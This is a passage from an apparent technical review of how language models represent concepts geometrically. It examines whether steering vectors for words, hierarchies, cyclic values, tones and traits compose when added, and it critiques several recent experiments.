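Acharya and colleagues also found that differences between unembedding vectors lie mostly in directions where the vocabulary varies a lot, while concept directions computed from activations lie mostly where it varies little. We would expect this from the causal inner product, since multiplying an unembedding direction by Cov(γ)⁻¹ shrinks its high-variance components the most. The pattern appears in the middle layers as well as the last one. But random directions show much of it too, and in four of the 17 models the concept directions showed it no more strongly than random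 ones.

### Pulling the inner product back from the output

The fourth candidate takes Cov(γ | λ), the context-dependent covariance that Park, Nief and colleagues use at the last layer, and carries it back through the Jacobian J to give G = J′Cov(γ | λ)J. Adding a small vector u then changes the output distribution by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about ½u′Gu. Picozzi compared this prediction with the measured change in 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt. The median ratio was 1.000, with a range of 0.95 to 1.22. The formula follows from calculus, so the comparison mainly shows that the approximation holds for steps of the size he used.

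*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses G to steer the model. A concept's probe β at the last layer corresponds to the probe q = J′β in the middle layer, where the method adds a multiple of G⁻¹q. Like dual steering, it recomputes the matrix as it goes and modifies it slightly so that the inverse exists. For small steps, adding this vector changes another concept, with probe r, in proportion to r′G⁻¹q. The two concepts therefore compose in that context if their probes are orthogonal under G⁻¹, meaning r′G⁻¹q = 0, which is the last layer's condition w′Mz = 0 with G⁻¹ in place of M.

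Wang and colleagues tested three verb contrasts, such as "run" to "runs", one at a time. They ran the same procedure with G and with the identity matrix, which gives the Euclidean version, and compared the results at the same change in the target concept. The Euclidean version typically disturbed the remaining words 1.30 times as much as G did in GPT-2 Small, 1.79 times as much in Llama-3-8B and 2.45 times as much in Qwen3-8B. The figures for the two larger models come from early and middle layers. About three quarters of the way through those models, the difference was no longer significant.

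This is the most direct evidence for any of the four candidates, because only the inner product changed. However, it covers a narrow kind of concept and counts only effects on the next token. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* also adds up a vector's effects over later positions, which suits a behaviour such as politeness better. G also changes with the context. Picozzi averaged it over a set of reference prompts, and the resulting vectors worked on new prompts while disturbing the reference prompts less than Euclidean vectors did, so a stored vector can keep some of the benefit.

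### Hierarchies of names and classes

Sakata and colleagues used Jacobians to study hierarchies in the middle layers, where they could include names of several tokens. In the prompt "Osaka is part of", the child's vector s is an earlier layer's activation at the last token of "Osaka". The parent's vector o is the average of a later layer's activations over the tokens of "Japan". Sakata and colleagues approximated the computation between them by a linear map,

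o ≈ Ws + b,

where W is the average Jacobian over the training examples and b is the average offset. They fitted a separate map for each domain and each level, such as city to country or country to region. To obtain a concept vector for "part of Japan", they ran the map backwards from "Japan", using only the strongest directions of W, then averaged over examples and rescaled the result to length 1.

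The data cover locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics, with classes such as "baseball player" and "media company" as parents. The researchers kept only facts each model had already learned. They tested the maps on branches they had not used for fitting. For locations, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the vector with the largest dot product was the correct parent's in 52–93% of cases, depending on the domain. To test steering, the researchers subtracted the old parent's vector at every layer and added the new one's. The new parent became more likely than the old one in 35–67% of cases. For example, Japan became more likely than India for the city of Silvassa, but "basketball player" remained more likely than "tennis player" for LeBron James. Concept vectors made by averaging the children's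 activations did worse on both tests.

A map fitted in one domain often still identified the right parents in another, but steering success fell sharply, almost to zero for some pairs of domains. The concept vectors of different domains formed similar overall shapes, but that does not make them interchangeable. A general "one level up" vector that works for both cities and athletes therefore seems unlikely.

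The method uses each concept vector as both a probe and a steering vector, which assumes the Euclidean inner product. It also doesn't test the orthogonality that Park, Choe and colleagues predict. India and Japan are siblings in the hierarchy, so by analogy with the last layer, exchanging one for the other should leave "part of Asia" unchanged. But the test compares only the old parent, India, with the new one, Japan. A success therefore shows that the contrast moved, but doesn't show whether the rest of the hierarchy stayed in place.

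### Inclusion has a direction, but a cosine does not

The concept "animal" includes the concept "dog". The cosine between their vectors is the same in either order, so it can show that the concepts are related but not which one includes the other.

In the theory of Park, Choe and colleagues, the lengths carry this information. Part (a) of their theorem says that v(dog)·v(animal) equals the squared length of v(animal). Dividing this dot product by the squared length of one of the vectors gives a ratio that depends on the order. In the earlier example with six orthonormal words, the results are

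v(dog)·v(animal) / |v(animal)|² = (1/3)/(1/3) = 1

v(animal)·v(dog) / |v(dog)|² = (1/3)/1 = 1/3

The dog vector contains the whole animal vector, but the animal vector contains only a third of the dog vector. If we rescale both vectors to length 1, these two fractions become equal, and we can no longer tell from them which concept is the broader one.

Gangloff tested a ratio of this kind on mathematical concepts, whose definitions determine which concepts include others. A language model wrote up to 90 texts about each concept. Each concept's vector was the average activation at the last token of its texts, minus the average over all concepts. Gangloff then used four models to examine 520 pairs, each consisting of a structure and a broader one that includes it.

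The ratio from a structure to its immediate parent averaged 0.72–0.85, not far from the ideal value of 1, and it fell steadily as concepts grew further apart. But it was no higher for broader structures than for unrelated ones at the same distance. It was larger in the correct order than in the reverse order in only 54–59% of pairs, where chance is 50%. The uncertainty intervals all include 50%, although most also allow a weak asymmetry. These vectors reflect how close two concepts are, but not reliably which one includes the other.

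Word statistics from the same texts gave the same result. Once Gangloff removed what these statistics explain, the relation with distance also disappeared. This agrees with Nava and Wyart's theory, which uses only the distance between words in a hierarchy and therefore contains no direction apart from the shape of the tree.

Part (a) failed almost completely for these concepts. With the estimator of Park, Choe and colleagues, applied to whitened activations, the cosine between the parent vector and the child vector minus the parent vector was −0.67 to −0.68 instead of 0. For unrelated concepts it was −0.70. If the child and parent vectors have equal lengths, these values imply a cosine of only about 0.1 between them.

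The models' activations encode the asymmetry of inclusion, even though the usual recipe for concept vectors loses it. Gangloff trained a probe on statements of the form "x is a c" and tested it on structures absent from its training data. The hard cases were near misses, such as the claim that the symmetric group S₃, which is a non-abelian group, is abelian. Given a true statement and a near miss, the probe scored the true one higher about 85% of the time in a 7-billion-parameter model and 98% of the time in a 32-billion-parameter one. Vectors built from questions about objects, read at the object's name, also separated members of a structure from non-members fairly well.

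The same vectors do not combine the way definitions do. A group is a monoid with inverses, and a division ring is a ring with inverses for its nonzero elements. If "with inverses" had its own direction, the differences group − monoid and division ring − ring would point the same way. The average cosine between differences that add the same requirement was only 0.03–0.06, compared with 0.005–0.014 for different requirements. For 14 structures, the best weighted sum of the vectors for the parts of a definition explained about 20% of the structure's vector, compared with 12–17% for random concepts.

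### Values on a circle

Some concepts have values that do not correspond to separate directions. Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that the middle layers of GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year as points on circles. According to Lee and colleagues, such cases refute the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, that every feature is a direction, but not the weaker claim that some features are.

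Place a value at angle θ on a circle of radius 1, so that its vector is p(θ) = (cos θ, sin θ). The sum of two such vectors is

p(θ₁) + p(θ₂) = 2 cos((θ₁ − θ₂)/2) · p((θ₁ + θ₂)/2)

The sum of two values' vectors points halfway between them and gets shorter as they move apart. If each month's vector has length 1, the sum of January and March points at February with length 1.73. The sum of January and February points between the two, where there is no month. January and July are opposite each other, so their sum is zero.

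Suppose the unembedding vectors of the seven weekdays are evenly spaced, in order, on a unit circle centred at the origin. Adding the vectors for Monday and Wednesday to a context embedding raises the scores of "Monday" and "Wednesday" by 0.78 each, but that of "Tuesday" by 1.25. The sum therefore doesn't mean "Monday or Wednesday", whereas the sum of dog and owl raises the scores of both animals equally, and by more than any other score.

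No single direction represents "one month later" either. The step from January to February points the opposite way from the step from July to August, so adding February − January to July gives a vector closer to June than to August. Moving every month forward by one requires a rotation rather than the addition of a fixed vector.

Word statistics may explain the circles as well. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found that how often two months appear together in text depends mainly on the interval between them. They proved that word vectors learned from such statistics vary as sines and cosines of the time of year. The predicted shapes closely matched word vectors trained on Wikipedia and activations in language models. The circle remained when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months, because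 the frequency of many other words also depends on the season.

Their result also shows that the circle is only the largest part of the pattern. Smaller parts go around two, three or more times a year, and they make the values more independent of one another. For weekdays, suppose the parts that go around once, twice and three times a week have squared sizes of 1, 1/4 and 1/9, which is roughly what the formula of Karkada and colleagues gives if co-occurrence falls off slowly with the interval. Adding Monday and Wednesday then raises each of those days by 0.98 and "Tuesday" by 0.94, so the sum favours all three about equally. If the three parts had equal sizes, the days would form a regular simplex and the sum would mean "Monday or Wednesday" again. Whether two values of a cyclic concept can be added therefore depends on dimensions outside the plane of the circle.

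A cyclic concept represented as a circle can still compose with a different concept. For example, the weekday may depend only on a representation's component in a plane, and the language only on its component along another direction. If that direction is orthogonal to every direction in the plane under a suitable inner product, adding a selective vector for French leaves the day unchanged.

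## Experiments that add several steering vectors

The experiments at the output layer added one concept's vector at a time. In earlier layers, several groups have added two or more vectors at once, mostly to combine behaviours such as brevity and empathy. In 2024, van der Weij and colleagues summed several behaviour vectors into one, largely without success, according to *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*. In 2025, Stolfo and colleagues successfully combined two instructions by adding each one's vector at a different layer, but they used one model and few prompts. Neither study showed whether the angle between the vectors explained the outcome.

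### Unequal lengths and conflicting directions

*ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) computed vectors for five conversational tones and for personality traits such as empathy and sycophancy. Each vector is the average difference between activations for prompts that ask for the trait and prompts that ask for its opposite.

At layer 7 of Llama-3.2-3B, the longest trait vector was 2.8 times as long as the shortest. The ratio was 1.4 at layer 14 and 1.6 at layer 21, and different traits had the longest vector at different layers. If two orthogonal vectors have lengths 2.8 and 1, their sum has a cosine of 0.94 with the long vector and 0.34 with the short one.

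In a linear model, the short vector would still have its full effect, so unequal lengths alone don't violate the criterion for additive composition. They matter because strong steering makes text incoherent. For each combination of traits, the researchers chose the largest strength that kept the text coherent, and a long vector can reach that limit before a short one has had much effect.

The vectors also point in conflicting or overlapping directions. At layer 14, the cosine was −0.45 between concise and expert and 0.46 between casual and empathetic. If we rescale each vector to length 1 and also use it as the probe for its own tone, adding one vector alone raises its probe's reading by 1. Adding both vectors in a pair raises each reading by 0.55 for concise and expert, and by 1.46 for casual and empathetic.

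In this linear picture, adjusting the strength of each sum corrects both errors. Multiplying the first sum by 1.82 and the second by 0.68 makes each one change every reading by exactly 1. But the corrected sum for concise and expert is 35% longer than the sum of two orthogonal vectors, so it probably reduces coherence more.

Ghasemi and colleagues report these angles but don't test whether they predict which pairs combine well. The angles also depend on the layer, so the same two tones can be nearly orthogonal at one layer and strongly opposed at another.

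### Rotating instead of adding

The ORBIT method rotates activations instead of adding a fixed vector to them. For each trait, it takes the trait's vector and a second direction along which the differences between its prompts vary most. The directions for all the traits span a joint subspace. For each new token, the method then takes three steps:

- It computes the dot product of the activation with each trait's vector, scaled to length 1. A trait with a negative dot product gets a weight equal to its size, and any other trait gets a weight of zero.
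- It adds the trait vectors with these weights to obtain a target direction.
- It turns the part of the activation inside the joint subspace to the target direction without changing its length, and leaves the rest of the activation alone.

For example, if two traits have orthogonal vectors and the activation's components along them are −3 and −1, the weights are 3 and 1, and the components become 3 and 1. An optional final step pushes the activation slightly further towards the traits.

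Rotation limits the strength of steering but doesn't remove conflicts between traits, because the target direction is a sum of trait vectors. When two traits have equal weights, the component along each is 71% of the rotated part's length if their vectors are orthogonal, but only 52% if their cosine is −0.45.

The researchers tested every combination of up to three tones from a set of five, and did the same with five traits. GPT-4o-Mini rated how strongly each answer showed the target traits, from 0 to 10. The table gives the average scores when two were targeted at once.

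| Model | Targets | No steering | Plain addition | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Two tones | 5.06 | 5.72 | 5.94 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Two tones | 5.07 | 6.00 | 6.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Two tones | 4.98 | 5.67 | 6.09 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Two traits | 1.76 | 2.50 | 4.03 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Two traits | 1.66 | 1.69 | 3.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Two traits | 1.69 | 2.27 | 3.36 |

Plain addition raised the average score in every row, but the average can rise even when one trait gets weaker. For pairs of tones in Llama-3.2-3B, the score of the less improved tone fell by 0.08 on average with addition and rose by 0.29 with ORBIT. With three tones, addition scored slightly higher than ORBIT in two of the three models.

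Scores for different numbers of target tones are not comparable. Unsteered answers should get the same average score whether the judge rates one tone or two, because every tone appears equally often among the pairs. But for Llama-3.2-3B, unsteered answers averaged 3.80 for single tones and 5.06 for pairs, probably because the judge rates a tone differently when it also rates another.

The results for personality traits are evidence against using the angle between vectors as the main predictor. Most pairs of trait vectors have small cosines, yet in Qwen-2.5-7B the gain from addition fell from 1.60 for one trait to 0.03 for two. The change in judging can hardly explain such a large drop. Safety training may have contributed, because it opposes deception and evil, which are among the five traits. The coherence limit may also have contributed by keeping the strengths low.

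The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of how the vectors are combined, because addition acts at one layer while ORBIT acts at two points in every layer. Ghasemi and colleagues suggest that intervening throughout the model explains why ORBIT can steer resistant traits. The choice of layer also has a large effect on addition. When they added the vectors for humour and sycophancy to Llama-3.1-8B, the score was 0.7 at layers 4 and 28 and 6.1 at layer 16, where coherence fell to 50 out of 100.

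A better-controlled comparison used rotation throughout and varied only how the rotations for different traits were merged. For "concise" and "expert", ORBIT raised the scores from 5.75 and 7.50 to 6.38 and 7.69, while averaging the two separate rotations gave 6.13 and 7.69. All the scores in this comparison are multiples of 1/16, rounded to two decimals, which suggests that each condition had 16 answers. If so, ORBIT's advantage on "concise" is four rating points summed over the 16 answers. The advantage was clearer for empathy and sycophancy, where only ORBIT noticeably raised sycophancy, from 1.94 to 3.44.

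### Language and conciseness

A language and a concise style should be easy to combine, because people can write briefly in any language. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* tested this combination with nine target languages in two Llama-3.1 and two Qwen2.5 models. Each language vector is the difference between the average activations for instructions in the target language and in English. The conciseness vector comes from comparing prompts with and without a request such as "Be concise". The researchers scaled every vector to length 1, then applied a separately chosen strength.

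The study added each vector at the layer where it worked well alone. For language and conciseness, these were layers 6 and 14 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and layers 12 and 28 in Qwen2.5-32B. The study therefore did not test summing two vectors at one layer.

The success score was the harmonic mean of three measures: the share of answers in the target language, the reduction in length, and relevance as rated by another language model. The harmonic mean is low if any of them is low. On 70 English prompts, the combined steering vectors generally scored below a written request for a short answer in the target language, and results varied widely between languages. Qwen2.5-14B did best and the smaller Llama model did worst.

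An answer can score well despite grammatical errors and missing content. When asked how vaccinations work and what herd immunity is, the steered Llama model replied in ungrammatical German that vaccines protect against infections, and that no infection means no illness and no pain. The study lists this answer as a success. It is short and in German, but it doesn't mention herd immunity.

The average language vector was nearly orthogonal to the conciseness vector in all layers, with a slightly positive cosine in late layers. The researchers conjecture that vectors must be orthogonal to compose. Across individual languages, success tended to drop more when the cosine was further from zero, but they describe this relationship as imperfect and the support for their conjecture as preliminary.

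By the time the activations reach layer 14, eight layers have transformed the change made at layer 6. The relevant angle would be between that transformed change and the conciseness vector, but the measured angles were between vectors computed at the same layer. The late layers, where the cosines were positive, also come after both interventions. And in a linear model, a small positive cosine would strengthen both effects rather than weaken them.

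Another possible explanation is that length is measured in tokens, and some languages need more tokens than others for the same text. If the target language needs 1.5 times as many tokens as English, an answer with half the content is only 25% shorter in tokens than the full English answer. The researchers acknowledge that tokenization may also affect the cosines, which were larger for languages that need more tokens.

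### Orthogonality without independence

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found that intervening on one direction can change how strongly a model represents another, even when the two are orthogonal. As *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) explains, orthogonality ensures only that a component along one direction doesn't affect a dot product with the other. This holds for activations at the same point in the network, but not necessarily after later layers process them.

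Later layers can break it in several ways. Let u = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1) be two steering vectors, and start from an activation of (0, 0). Suppose a neuron in the next layer outputs

max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.5)

where x₁ and x₂ are the activation's two components. Adding u alone or v alone leaves the output at 0, because the sum stays below the threshold. Adding both gives 0.5. Whatever this neuron contributes to the text therefore appears only when both vectors are present. No measurement of u and v separately would predict it.

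Another neuron might output max(0, x₁) and write the result along v. Adding u would then strengthen v's concept one layer later. A linear layer can also produce this off-target effect by writing along v in response to u, but interactions between the two vectors require a nonlinear function.

Normalisation makes steering vectors interact even if no neuron combines their concepts. Suppose an activation contains v, and we add a vector u that is orthogonal to the activation and has the same length. The activation's length grows by a factor of √2, so when the next normalisation step divides by that length, v's contribution ends up 29% smaller than it would be without u. Long steering vectors can therefore weaken one another at any angle.

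### Overlaps between many features

The features that sparse autoencoders learn make it possible to study overlaps among many directions at once. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, argue that the angle is only one of three factors. They define the effective interference between features i and j as

I = ρ π M

where ρ is the cosine between the features, π is how often both are active, and M is the average product of their strengths when they are. The definition gives zero for orthogonal features, so it doesn't cover the effects of later layers. It describes what can differ between pairs with the same nonzero angle.

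For example, a pair with a cosine of 0.3 that is active together in 0.1% of texts has a ρπ of 0.0003. A pair with a cosine of 0.05 that is active together in 10% of texts has a ρπ of 0.005, more than 16 times as much. But when we steer with both features of a pair, they are always active together, so the pair with the larger cosine interferes more. Steering can therefore expose overlaps that rarely matter in ordinary text.

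Costa and Tolooshams trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on layer 8 of Pythia-160M. Overlap across all features rose during training, while effective interference fell from its peak. In the more constrained designs, training separated the features that were often active together but not the whole set. Training creates less pressure to separate concepts that rarely occur together, and these may be the ones someone wants to combine by steering.

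Most autoencoders use one vector to detect a feature and another to write it. When the two vectors could differ, the writing vectors of features that were often active together tended to have positive cosines, but the dot product of one feature's detecting vector with the other's writing vector stayed near zero. Two writing vectors can therefore overlap without disturbing detection, just as two steering vectors can overlap without affecting each other's probes. The study didn't steer the model, and it cautions that such interference need not harm later behaviour.

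Two other studies suggest that overlap matters. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) found in a numerical example that, after an intervention on a single feature, the output was closer to the intended one when features overlapped less. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) used the similarity between concept representations to predict a model's own errors on examples that combine several concepts. Most similarity measures were predictive in most settings, but the study did not test whether they predict the effects of adding steering vectors.

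### A predicted limit on how many features can combine

Cosines between individual pairs of features can understate how much two groups of features overlap. A vector that has a cosine of only 0.1 with each of 100 orthogonal features lies entirely in the subspace they span, because the squares of the cosines add up to 1. Zhou (2026), in *Structural Instability of Feature Composition*, therefore uses principal angles. The smallest principal angle between two groups is the smallest angle between any combination of features from one group and any combination from the other. If each group has only one feature, this is the angle between the two features' lines.

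Zhou also predicts a threshold beyond which sums activate unrelated features. Let δ be the number of available features per dimension and γ the number that are active. The threshold γ* should satisfy

√γ* + √(2(δ − γ*) log(1/Δ)) = 1, with 1/Δ ≈ e(δ − γ*)/√(2π)

The idea is that each active feature adds a small positive or negative amount to the inactive ones, and neurons that cut off negative values keep these amounts from cancelling.

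The formula fails for large sets of features. With two features per dimension, the left side is at least 1.4 for every γ between 0 and 1, so no threshold exists. The paper's underlying definition has a similar problem because it requires the sum to have no positive dot product with any inactive feature. If random inactive features outnumber the dimensions by more than two to one in a high-dimensional space, almost certainly no nonzero vector meets this requirement, so even a single active feature would fail. Sparse autoencoders usually have many more than two features per dimension.

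Zhou compared the prediction with features that the vision-language model Qwen-VL computes from CLEVR, a set of images of simple coloured shapes. Unwanted activation stayed small at low densities and rose abruptly at higher ones, and it rose earlier for correlated features than the theory predicts for random ones. Related features plausibly interfere sooner. But Zhou measured the activation of unrelated features, not changes in the model's answers, so the experiment doesn't show when steering would fail.

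### Removing overlap before adding

If overlap is the problem, one remedy is to change the vectors before summing them. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) describes two simple methods for traits that share a layer. One averages the two vectors after scaling each by its best strength. This average points in the same direction as their sum and is half as long, so it doesn't change the angle between the traits. The other method subtracts from the second vector its component along the first:

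v₂ − (v₂·v₁)v₁, where v₁ has length 1

The table applies this to the two pairs of tones from before, again using each original vector as the probe for its own tone.

| Pair | Plain sum: change in each reading | After subtraction: first tone | After subtraction: second tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise; expert (cosine −0.45) | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Casual; empathetic (cosine 0.46) | 1.46 | 1.00 | 1.25 |

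Subtraction keeps the second tone from interfering with the first, but not the reverse. When the tones are opposed, it leaves the second tone weaker than plain addition does. The result also depends on which tone comes first.

A learned method can avoid this asymmetry but may still steer weakly. MAT-STEER, published in 2025, trains steering vectors with a penalty for overlap and adjusts their strength at each token. When Ghasemi and colleagues tested it on pairs of traits in Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the average score from 1.42 to 1.51, while plain addition reached 2.04 and ORBIT 3.08. MAT-STEER kept the text more coherent than either.

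The measured overlap may also come from correlated labels in the data. Suppose two concepts have orthogonal effects of equal size, each occurs in half the examples, and their labels have a correlation of 0.5. The difference between average activations with and without the first concept then includes half of the second concept's effect, and the difference for the second concept includes half of the first's. The two difference vectors therefore have a cosine of 0.8.

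*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) found a bias of this kind in a speech model. About a third of the apparent similarity between emotion vectors came from using the same speakers for every emotion. With different speakers, the angry vector had a cosine of 0.65 with a second version of itself and 0.60 with the surprise vector, so 0.60 is close to the highest value one could expect here. Emotions whose vectors were nearly as similar to another emotion's vector as to a second version of themselves also tended to miss their target when steered. The angle therefore did help explain off-target effects in this case, but the reported comparison covers individual emotion vectors, not sums of them.

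### Directions trained for low overlap

Zhou and Gerych (2026), in *ConceptBasis*, changed the representation to reduce overlap. They trained small networks, called adapters, on top of SigLIP 2, which they left unchanged. SigLIP 2 is a model that matches images to text, not a language model that generates text.

The study labelled images with 256 concepts, such as "red" and "round". To account for correlated labels, it used a regression on all the labels at once to estimate each concept's effect with the others held fixed. Training then penalised overlap between these estimated effects while keeping images matched to their captions.

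To test addition, the researchers took ten attributes of an image, added their directions after adjusting for scale, and ranked 278 images from unseen classes by how well they matched the sum. The score is the share of searches that ranked the original image in the top five. Random ranking would place it there about 2% of the time. The table also gives the root mean square of the cosines between all concept directions.

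| Adapter training | Directions used for the sum | Overlap | Top-five score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching captions only | Differences of averages | 0.171 | 57.2% |
| Matching captions only | Regression effects | 0.111 | 57.5% |
| Matching captions only | Regression effects, made orthogonal afterwards | 0 | 65.7% |
| Penalty on overlap between differences of averages | Differences of averages | 0.124 | 62.0% |
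| Penalty on overlap between differences of averages | Regression effects | 0.109 | 51.8% |
| Penalty on overlap between regression effects (ConceptBasis) | Regression effects | 0.057 | 72.8% |
| Searching by combined attributes | Regression effects | 0.104 | 82.2% |

ConceptBasis reduced the overlap to slightly below that of random directions in 256 dimensions, which is about 0.063, and it improved retrieval. But overlap doesn't predict the scores well across the table. Exactly orthogonal directions did worse than ConceptBasis, and three versions with an overlap of 0.104 to 0.111 scored from 51.8% to 82.2%. Making the directions orthogonal after training recovered only about half of ConceptBasis's gain. Zhou and Gerych suggest that the image embeddings still mix the concepts, and that changing the directions afterwards can't undo this.

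This is the clearest evidence that reducing the overlap between directions can help when adding them. However, the score is linear and comes at the end of an image-matching model, so no later layers can create interactions. The retrieval results also don't show whether adding directions can steer generated text.

### Variation from prompt to prompt

Even a single vector can work on one prompt and fail on the next, which limits how well any fixed angle between vectors could predict the effect of adding them. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute this to overlap among concepts. For each prompt, they define an axis from the model's current activation to one that expresses the target concept. A general steering vector points partly along this axis and partly to the side. The sideways part can help the concept appear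 or suppress it, depending on which other concepts it strengthens. "Cylindrical" refers to this arrangement of directions around a central axis.

The experiments tested 100 concepts in Gemma-2B-IT and LLaMA2-7B-Chat at two layers each, with another language model as the judge. At layer 9 of Gemma, reducing the sideways part made the concept appear only at higher steering strengths but kept the text coherent for longer, so the sideways part isn't simply noise to remove.

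Gao and colleagues also tested whether the same vector has similar effects on prompts with similar axes. At the same layer, the similarity between two prompts' axes had almost no correlation (−0.034) with the difference between the strengths at which the concept first appeared. They conclude that the axis doesn't determine which sideways directions help. Noise in measuring those strengths could also produce a correlation near zero.

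The study did not add any two concept vectors together, but its account suggests a problem with doing so. Most of the second vector would be perpendicular to the first concept's direction, and the effect of that perpendicular part would depend on the prompt. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that concepts whose direction changes between inputs are harder to steer with a single vector. The cosine between two averaged vectors does not show this variation.

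### Which kinds of pairs researchers have tested

Most of the pairs of steering vectors that researchers have added involve behaviours, and the theory makes no predictions about those. The table matches each test to the most similar kind of pair in the earlier table of predictions.

| Vectors or features added | Nearest predicted kind | What the test measured | Role of the angle |
|---|---|---|---|
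| Concise and expert; empathy and sycophancy; other tones and traits | Behaviours without words of their own | A judge's ratings of generated text | Reported for some pairs, not tested |
| A language and conciseness | A contrast with its own words, and a behaviour without them | Language, length and relevance of generated text | Compared informally across languages |
| Features of simple coloured shapes | Probably separable attributes, such as colour and shape | Activation of unrelated features | Correlated features compared with a prediction for random ones |
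| Ten attributes of an image | A mixture of kinds | Image retrieval | Changed through training |

An answer can be both concise and expert, so the two concepts are not opposites in the theory's sense, even though their directions have a negative cosine. Language and conciseness are separable in the everyday sense, but the theorems don't apply to this pair because no fixed set of tokens is concise. The image attributes may include parent and child concepts, but the retrieval scores don't distinguish these from other attributes.

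None of these experiments added the standard separable pair, male to female and English to French, in a middle layer. None added a broad contrast to a narrower one inside it, such as plant to animal and mammal to bird. They also didn't test the predicted failures, such as counting a parent twice by adding "animal" and "dog", getting "dog or owl" by adding two siblings, or leaving English without choosing a language by adding the vectors for French and Russian. The emotion study compared the individual vectors for opposites such as joy and sadness, but not their sum. Sakata and colleagues added one parent's vector while subtracting another's, but that steers a single contrast between siblings and doesn't combine two concepts.
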